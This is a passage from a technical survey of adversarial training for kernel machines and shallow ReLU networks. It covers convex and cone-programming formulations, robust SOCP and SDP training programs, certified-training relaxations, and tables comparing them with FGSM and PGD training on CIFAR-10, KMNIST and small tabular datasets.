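For larger datasets, *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) minimizes the same upper bound by stochastic gradient descent. Each update samples some training images and some random features, which are cosine functions whose products average to the Gaussian kernel, so the method never stores the kernel matrix. The table shows accuracy in percent on automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10, with 12,000 images and an ℓ∞ attack radius of 8/255.

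| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel SVM | 75.65 | 65.10 | 63.32 | 18 |
| Kernel SVM with the feature-space ball | 75.22 | 74.65 | 66.37 | 19 |
| Robust linear SVM in CVX | 73.65 | 70.00 | 60.39 | 671 |

The robust kernel SVM gained almost 10 points under FGSM but only 3 under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have been misleading. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier unless the loss is flat, so PGD should not lower accuracy by another 10 points, as it does in the last row. Either FGSM was failing on some images or the two attacks had different settings.

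With a Gaussian kernel and the same input radius for every example, an ordinary SVM could in principle match the robust one, because every example then has the same feature-space radius r. The scaling argument for the hinge loss applies as it did for linear classifiers, so an ordinary kernel SVM with a different C has the same boundary. A fair baseline would therefore be an ordinary kernel SVM with C tuned for robust accuracy. The argument fails for polynomial kernels of degree 2 or more because the feature-space radius varies with the norm of the input.

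Ribeiro and colleagues studied the regression version. They let the adversary move φ(x) anywhere in a feature-space ball of radius r, which gives the worst-case squared error exactly:

(|y − f(x)| + r‖w‖)².

Their solver extends the one for linear regression described earlier. Each round now solves a kernel ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on ‖w‖²), which takes on the order of n³ operations. The table gives R² on the Abalone dataset, with attacks on the inputs rather than on the features.

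| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Feature-space radius proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

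A larger feature-space radius protected the model better against the ℓ∞ attack but made it less accurate when there was no attack. Training on input perturbations hardly helped, even though the attacks perturb the inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimize. The input-perturbation baseline may also have been poorly trained, since neither its inner search nor its 300 passes of gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the optimum. Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification to future work.

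### A penalty on the slope

Yadav and colleagues considered feature-space balls too conservative and approximated the worst case in the input space instead. For two classes and the logistic loss h, write m = yf(x) for the margin. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Near x, the score is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, where ∇f(x) is its gradient with respect to the input.
2. The loss is then roughly h(m) + h′(m)·y∇f(x)·δ.
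3. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of this expression over the ball is h(m) + ρ|h′(m)|·‖∇f(x)‖∗.
4. The slope |h′(m)| of the logistic loss is never above 1, so h(m) + ρ‖∇f(x)‖∗ is at least as large.

The expression in step 3 is generally not convex in f, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on f. Step 4 removes this difficulty. The gradient ∇f(x) is linear in w, so its norm is convex, and the training problem

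minimize Σ [h(yᵢf(xᵢ)) + ρ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖∗] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

is convex too.

The solution is no longer a weighted sum of kernels alone. It also needs the kernels' derivatives:

f(x) = Σ [cᵢk(x, xᵢ) + gᵢ·∇k(x, xᵢ)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ and each gᵢ is a list of d numbers. For 12,000 images of 784 pixels, this makes about 9.4 million coefficients. With the hinge loss and ℓ2 perturbations, the problem would be an SOCP with one cone per example, since ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂ ≤ tᵢ is a second-order cone constraint. But the matrix that links the coefficients would have about 89 trillion entries, far too many for a general-purpose solver.

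Yadav and colleagues avoid this matrix by storing one perturbation δᵢ per image. Each update samples a batch of 128 images, moves their perturbations along ∇f(xᵢ), clips the perturbations to the ℓ∞ ball and adjusts those images' coefficients. The method resembles adversarial training, but it computes the gradients at the original images and keeps the perturbations from one update to the next.

The result can be too high or too low. At a margin of 3, the slope of the logistic loss is about 0.05, so step 4 makes the penalty about 20 times too large. For a linear classifier, ∇f(x) is w everywhere, and the method reduces to logistic regression with the ordinary penalty nρ‖w‖∗. The result can also be too low because step 1 ignores curvature. At the top of the single bump, the gradient and penalty are both zero, although the score can fall to 0.882. A low training objective therefore does not guarantee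 robustness.

For more than two classes, they use a similar penalty but restrict the coefficients to keep their number manageable, which makes the problem nonconvex.

### Kernel machines and networks under attack

Yadav and colleagues also compared kernel machines with neural networks on three datasets of small greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They attacked each model with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoPGD, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. The table shows accuracy on all ten KMNIST classes at an ℓ∞ radius of 40/255. LeNet is a small convolutional network.

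| Model | Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | Ordinary | 73.4% |
| LeNet | Adversarial, radius 16/255 | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network | Adversarial, radius 16/255 | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel SVM | Ordinary | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | Ordinary | 12.5% |

The attack radius was 2.5 times the radius used to train the networks, so the table measures robustness to perturbations much larger than those in training. The kernel cannot be the main reason for the top score, because the SVM also used a Gaussian kernel and scored 57 points lower. The three kernel machines had different losses, and the researchers tuned each one separately for accuracy on unperturbed images. Kernel logistic regression did have a drawback, because it was less accurate than almost all the other models when there was no attack.

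The smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbations of individual images support the same conclusion. On KMNIST, the typical image needed a perturbation nearly twice as large to fool kernel logistic regression as to fool either adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained kernel machine was the most robust model in these tests, but it had the lowest accuracy on unperturbed FashionMNIST images.

Adversarial training of the kernel machine was also slow. On one GPU, it took about 15 minutes for two classes and 24 hours for ten. Adversarial training of LeNet took 2 minutes for two classes and 12 minutes for ten, and ordinary kernel logistic regression took 5 seconds and 30 seconds.

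These accuracies are upper estimates, and the feature-space bound gives no useful lower estimate. At σ = 2, the width chosen for the adversarially trained ten-class model, the bound can't certify any image at a radius of 40/255. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this unlikely. When they checked with SPSA, they found misleading gradients only in random-feature approximations of the Laplacian kernel, a sharply peaked relative of the Gaussian. SPSA is a weaker check where the score is almost flat, because small input changes barely affect the output there. This weakness matters because the classifiers seemed more robust with narrower kernels, which flatten out sooner.

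Kernel machines had a smaller advantage on colour photographs. They beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percent on four of five randomly chosen pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines against ℓ2 attacks and more robust against ℓ∞ attacks.

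## Can neural networks be trained robustly by cone programming?

For a network with one hidden layer, a cone program can determine all the weights, and a robust version gives the exact worst-case loss of the resulting network on the training examples. However, the robust program excludes some good networks, and its full set of constraints is far too large for most datasets. For deeper networks, convex optimization usually only bounds the maximum loss over perturbations, and the weights must still be found by gradient descent.

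### One linear model per pattern

A network with one hidden layer has a weight vector uⱼ and an output weight aⱼ for each hidden unit. Its score is

f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x).

The function max(0, t) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A unit is on for an input if uⱼ·x is positive and off otherwise. Appending a constant feature to every input can supply offsets. Training is nonconvex because the score multiplies aⱼ by uⱼ and units switch on and off as their weights change.

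Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, removed both obstacles by listing patterns. The pattern of a unit records which training examples it is on for. A finite training set allows only finitely many patterns, and on the training examples a unit with a known pattern is linear in its weights. Let s_pi be 1 if pattern p is on for example i, and 0 if it is off. Each pattern gets two vectors, v_p for units with positive output weights and w_p for units with negative ones. The score of example i is then θᵢ·xᵢ, where

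θᵢ = Σ s_pi(v_p − w_p), summed over the patterns p.

With the hinge loss, the training problem becomes

minimize (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢθᵢ·xᵢ) + β Σ (‖v_p‖₂ + ‖w_p‖₂)

subject to (2s_pi − 1)v_p·xᵢ ≥ 0 and (2s_pi − 1)w_p·xᵢ ≥ 0 for every p and i.

The constraints make each vector produce its assigned pattern. The penalty needs one second-order cone per vector, so the whole problem is an SOCP.

This problem has the same optimal value as ordinary training with the penalty (β/2) Σ (‖uⱼ‖₂² + aⱼ²), provided the network is wide enough. Given any network, summing |aⱼ|uⱼ over all units that share a pattern and the sign of aⱼ gives vectors that satisfy the constraints and produce the same scores. Their penalty is no larger, because ‖uⱼ‖₂|aⱼ| is at most ½(‖uⱼ‖₂² + aⱼ²). Conversely, each nonzero v_p becomes a unit with weights v_p/√‖v_p‖₂ and output weight √‖v_p‖₂, which has the same penalty. Each nonzero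 w_p is converted the same way, but with a negative output weight. The network therefore needs one unit per nonzero vector, and some optimal solution has at most n + 1 nonzero vectors.

For example, suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 and −1, both with label +1, and there is no offset. No linear classifier labels both correctly. There are two patterns, each on for one input and off for the other. For a small β, the program's solution is v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, which gives the network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|.

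### How many patterns there are

A unit's pattern changes when the hyperplane on which it switches passes over a training example. For n examples whose data matrix has rank r (the number of independent directions in the data), Pilanci and Ergen give the bound

P ≤ 2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1.

| Examples | Rank | Largest possible number of patterns |
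|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 40 | 3 | 1,562 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 600 | 147 | about 10¹⁴³ |

For a fixed rank, the number grows polynomially with the number of examples, but it grows exponentially with the rank. The bound on interior-point operations, d³r³(n/r)^(3r), is 10⁶⁶ for 1,000 examples with ten independent features. Pilanci and Ergen note that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the dimension unless P = NP, even for a network with two hidden units.

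They suggested sampling patterns instead. The procedure draws a random vector, records which examples have a positive inner product with it, and repeats this until it has enough patterns. Patterns that were not sampled get zero weights. The result is still a valid network with a known training loss, but a better one may exist.

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, proved that once this procedure has sampled enough patterns, drawing one more is unlikely to reduce the training loss. For 600 examples, about 12,000 patterns are enough for 90 percent confidence that one more has at most a 10 percent chance of reducing the loss. The theorem doesn't bound the distance to the true optimum, because a pattern that random vectors rarely produce could still reduce the loss a great deal.

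In a test on 40 random points in the plane, the loss settled once the program had about 128 patterns. Bai and colleagues contrasted this with a theoretical limit of 11,239 patterns, but a sharper formula gives at most 80 without an offset and 1,562 with one. The test therefore provides little evidence about sampling a tiny fraction of the patterns.

### Adding the balls

When an input can move anywhere in a ball, a hidden unit may switch on or off inside the ball, and the score is then no longer linear there. Bai and colleagues prevented this by requiring each pattern to hold throughout every ball:

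(2s_pi − 1)v_p·(xᵢ + δ) ≥ 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

This has the same form as the margin constraint of a linear classifier, with the on/off sign of the pattern in place of the label. Its robust counterpart is therefore

(2s_pi − 1)v_p·xᵢ ≥ ρ‖v_p‖∗,

and the same holds for w_p. Inside the ball around xᵢ the network's score is now exactly θᵢ·(xᵢ + δ), so the smallest margin is yᵢθᵢ·xᵢ − ρ‖θᵢ‖∗. The robust training problem is

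minimize (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢθᵢ·xᵢ + ρ‖θᵢ‖∗) + β Σ (‖v_p‖₂ + ‖w_p‖₂)

subject to the robust pattern constraints.

In the example with inputs 1 and −1 and a radius of 0.25, the robust margin of the first input is v₁ − 0.25v₁. Setting it to 1 gives v₁ = 4/3, and likewise v₂ = −4/3. The resulting network f(x) = (4/3)|x| equals 1 at 0.75 and −0.75, the points in the two balls where its score is lowest.

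For ℓ2 balls, both dual norms are Euclidean. Each vector v_p needs one cone, which can be shared by its penalty and its n pattern constraints, and each θᵢ needs its own cone. With 600 examples of 147 features and 36 patterns, the program has 10,584 weights, 43,200 pattern constraints and 672 cones. For ℓ∞ balls, the dual norms can be written as linear constraints, but the penalty still needs 72 cones, one for each v_p.

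### An upper bound on the adversarial loss

For the hinge loss, Bai and colleagues proved that a formula using dual norms gives the inner maximum over δ exactly. They also proved that the whole convex program gives an upper bound on the optimal value of ordinary adversarial training. The bound assumes that the program includes every pattern that can occur for any perturbed version of the data, and that the network has at least one hidden unit for each nonzero vector in the solution. It becomes an equality when the radius is zero.

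The bound holds because every solution of the program corresponds to a real network whose worst-case loss on the training balls equals the convex objective. This argument works for any subset of patterns, so sampling patterns doesn't weaken the guarantee for the resulting network. Patterns that occur only on perturbed inputs can be left out, because the constraints require any nonzero v_p to produce pattern p on the original inputs, so v_p must be zero for those patterns.

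The gap arises because the constraints exclude some networks. With ℓ2 balls, the hyperplane where a unit switches must be at least ρ from every training input, regardless of the labels. Two inputs less than 2ρ apart must therefore lie on the same side of it.

This can be a severe restriction. Take one input with label +1 at the centre of a circle of radius 5, 20 evenly spaced inputs with label −1 on the circle, and ρ = 1. Balls with different labels are 3 apart, and an ordinary network separates them easily. It needs a constant of 1 and eight hidden units whose weight vectors u₁, …, u₈ have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions:

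f(x) = 1 − Σ max(0, uⱼ·x − 1).

The score is 1 throughout the central ball and below −1.6 throughout the others, so the worst-case hinge loss is zero. But neighbouring inputs on the circle are only 1.56 apart, so in the convex program each unit must be either on for all the circle inputs or off for all of them. Each unit must also be in the same state at the centre, because the centre is the average of the circle inputs. The network is therefore linear on the training set and can't label all 21 inputs correctly, even without perturbations.

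High-dimensional images are usually farther apart than this, so the restriction may matter less for them. The guarantee doesn't extend to new inputs, because a unit may switch inside the ball around a new input. Measuring robust accuracy on test data therefore requires an attack or a separate verification method, whereas a linear classifier needs only the dual-norm formula.

### Comparison with FGSM and PGD training

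The main experiment used 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, each reduced to 147 values. The ℓ∞ radius was 10, presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale. The convex programs used 36 sampled patterns, which corresponds to at most 72 hidden units. PGD took 40 steps of size ρ/30. The table gives averages over seven runs.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
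| Ordinary, gradient descent | 79.56% | 47.09% | 45.60% | 0.315 |
| Ordinary, convex program | 81.01% | 0.49% | 0.36% | 0.007 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 75.30% | 61.03% | 60.99% | 0.837 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 76.56% | 62.48% | 62.44% | 0.822 |
| Robust convex program | 78.36% | 66.95% | 66.81% | 0.651 |

The network trained with the robust convex program was 4.4 points more accurate under a PGD attack than the one from PGD training, and 1.8 points more accurate without an attack. The program also reached a lower objective, even though it minimizes an upper bound, so gradient descent had stopped well short of the best network. On 34 random points in the plane, with weak regularization, the convex program separated all the perturbation boxes, while the boundary from PGD training cut through one of them.

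The second row shows that global optimization can make a network less robust. Solving the ordinary training problem much more accurately produced a network with almost no resistance to attack, whereas gradient descent on the same kind of network kept 46 percent accuracy under attack.

*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, also reports times for Mammographic Masses, a medical dataset with five features. The experiment used 581 training records, 120 patterns and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.12 on standardized features.

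| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient descent | 81.14% | 57.83% | 52.75% | 5.0 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 81.35% | 75.82% | 74.00% | 143.0 |
| Robust convex program | 80.00% | 75.72% | 75.68% | 38.3 |

Here the convex program was almost four times as fast as PGD training, but the accuracies were close. The 1.7-point difference under PGD is about four of the 249 test records. The convex program's objective was higher than that of PGD training (0.97 against 0.70), so the excluded networks or the missing patterns did affect the objective on this dataset.

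The speed advantage is unlikely to hold on larger datasets. Bai and colleagues trained non-robust networks on 11,809 full-size MNIST images of twos and eights with 24 patterns. With the squared loss, gradient descent took 74 seconds and reached 98.9 percent accuracy. A general-purpose solver, the kind used in the robust experiments, took more than four hours and reached 71 percent, because its nearly exact solution overfitted. The program has 37,632 weights, so a dense Newton matrix would take up 11 GB. A splitting method that factors its matrix once, as SCS does, matched the accuracy of gradient descent after ten iterations, which took 802 seconds.

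### Polynomial activations

Replacing the ReLU by a quadratic function removes the need for patterns. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, used

σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47,

which approximates the ReLU near zero. The network's score is then a quadratic function of the input, and its minimum over an ℓ2 ball can be found exactly even if the function isn't convex.

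The tool for this is the S-procedure, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions. Suppose the score must satisfy yf(x + δ) ≥ m for every δ in the ball. This is true exactly when some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies

yf(x + δ) − m − λ(ρ² − ‖δ‖₂²) ≥ 0 for every δ, inside the ball or not.

If such a λ exists, the requirement holds inside the ball because the subtracted term is nonnegative there. The theorem shows the converse, that such a λ exists whenever the requirement holds inside the ball. For example, if yf(x + δ) = 1 − δ² with a single feature and ρ = 0.5, the condition becomes 1 − m − 0.25λ + (λ − 1)δ² ≥ 0. This can hold for every δ only if λ is at least 1, and λ = 1 gives the largest possible m, 0.75, which is the true minimum of yf(x + δ) inside the ball.

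A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so each example contributes a semidefinite constraint. Two further matrices replace the network's weights. The resulting problem is an SDP rather than an SOCP, and its optimal value equals that of adversarial training instead of only bounding it. The theorem requires ℓ2 perturbations, a convex loss that never increases with the margin, hidden weight vectors of length 1 and a penalty on Σ|aⱼ|. The network must also be wide enough, and 2(d + 1) hidden units always suffice.

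This exactness makes the program large. For 784-pixel images, each example needs a matrix with 785 rows, so 10,000 examples would require about 3 billion distinct matrix entries. Kuelbs and colleagues solved the exact problem only for two small datasets, using the SCS solver.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Smaller FGSM attack | Larger FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | Ordinary | 99.3% | 67.9% (0.6) | 15.0% (0.9) |
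| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | Robust | 99.3% | 82.9% (0.6) | 76.4% (0.9) |
| Ionosphere | Ordinary | 83.1% | 71.8% (0.1) | 52.1% (0.25) |
| Ionosphere | Robust | 80.3% | 76.1% (0.1) | 64.8% (0.25) |

The ℓ∞ attack radii are in brackets. Training used ℓ2 radii of 1.5 and 1.45, so the attacks used a different norm from training. The comparison is between the same network trained with and without robustness, and doesn't include PGD training. Kuelbs and colleagues also derived an SDP that computes the exact ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, so robustness to ℓ2 perturbations can be measured without an attack. On the breast-cancer data, the average distance to the boundary for correctly classified examples grew with the training radius up to about 1.5. Above 2.3, the network gave every input the same label.

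### Retraining the last two layers

To handle larger images, Kuelbs and colleagues replaced the last two layers of ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network already trained on images. For the ReLU version, they sampled 500 patterns, turned the pattern constraints into penalties and minimized the objective with Adam, a standard gradient method. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks.

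| Network | Share of images used | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ReLU layers | 100% | 92.0% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 40.1% |
| Robust polynomial layers | 1% | 93.4% | 55.8% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| Robust ReLU layers | 1% | 93.5% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 100% | 92.8% | 52.0% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 94.0% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 17.0% |

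In the first three rows, the share of images refers only to the new layers, since the earlier layers were already trained. The polynomial layers did better with few images, which Kuelbs and colleagues attribute to the layers' limited flexibility.

The accuracy gains are large but don't come with a guarantee against pixel changes. The ReLU program protects against movements in an ℓ1 ball of radius 40 around the features that enter the last two layers, and nothing limits how far a small pixel change can move those features. The baseline, sharpness-aware minimization, is also weak, because it searches for weights whose neighbours also have low loss and doesn't train on attacked images. The 46 percent accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network at 8/255 is a stronger benchmark. The 17 percent accuracy of ordinary training suggests the attack here was fairly weak, because multi-step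 attacks of this size usually reduce such networks' accuracy to nearly zero.

### What depth changes

Convex reformulations exist for some deeper networks, but the numbers of patterns in different layers multiply. Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures*, derived a program for three-layer convolutional networks that needs separate weights for every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer pattern. Sampling 1,000 patterns in each layer would produce a million pairs. Bai and colleagues outlined robust versions of these programs but did not test them.

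If units are free to switch inside the ball, the worst case no longer has a closed form. Finding the smallest perturbation that fools a ReLU network is NP-hard, as Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. Certified training therefore replaces the exact inner problem with a convex relaxation:

1. For each hidden unit, compute limits l and u on its input t over the whole ball.
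2. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off, and its output z is 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on, and z = t.
3. Otherwise, replace z = max(0, t) by the triangle z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).
4. Minimize the margin over the ball subject to these constraints.

Every output the network can produce satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the minimum is never above the true robust margin. If the minimum is positive, no perturbation in the ball changes the label. The relaxed problem is a linear program for an ℓ∞ ball and an SOCP for an ℓ2 ball, where the constraint is ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ. Cone programming is used here to check a network rather than to choose its weights.

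The relaxation loses information about how units depend on one another. Suppose two units both receive the same input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the margin is 1 + z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the units' outputs. The real outputs are always equal, so the margin is 1. In the relaxed problem, x = 0 allows z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0.5, so the certified margin is only 0.5. Such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

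Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, used this kind of relaxation to compute an upper bound on the loss, and trained networks to minimize that bound. They used the dual of the linear program so that they didn't have to solve it exactly at every training step. On MNIST, they trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. For correctly classified examples, the certified distance to the decision boundary rose from about 0.007 after ordinary training to 0.1. Because 0.007 is only a lower bound on the true distance, part of this rise may come from a tighter relaxation rather than a more robust network.

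Training remains nonconvex in this method because the bound is not convex in the network's weights. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly is also slow. Zhu and colleagues cite a study that needed 10,000 processor cores to bound every unit in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Faster methods place z between two straight lines instead of inside the triangle, which gives a closed-form bound. To tighten this bound, Zhu and colleagues penalized the difference between the relaxed solution and the real network's response to the same perturbation during training. This increased certified accuracy in all their experiments.

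A tighter relaxation doesn't always produce a better network. Interval bound propagation, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit, would certify a margin of 0 instead of 0.5 in the example with two equal units. Yet Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it trains much more robust networks than convex relaxations do for large ℓ∞ perturbations. They expect convex relaxations to remain useful for other cases, such as ℓ2 perturbations of convolutional networks.

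Bai and colleagues compared relaxation-based training with their own convex program on the bird and ship images. Under PGD attack, the linear relaxation reached 58.7 percent accuracy and a semidefinite relaxation 40.5 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for PGD training and 66.8 percent for the convex program. These figures don't include the share of test images that relaxations can certify, which is their main advantage.

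PGD training works for any network whose gradients can be computed, but it requires several extra gradient calculations per update and gives no lower bound on robust accuracy. Researchers therefore test the trained networks with much stronger attacks than those used in training. Robey used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with 100 iterations and five restarts on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.
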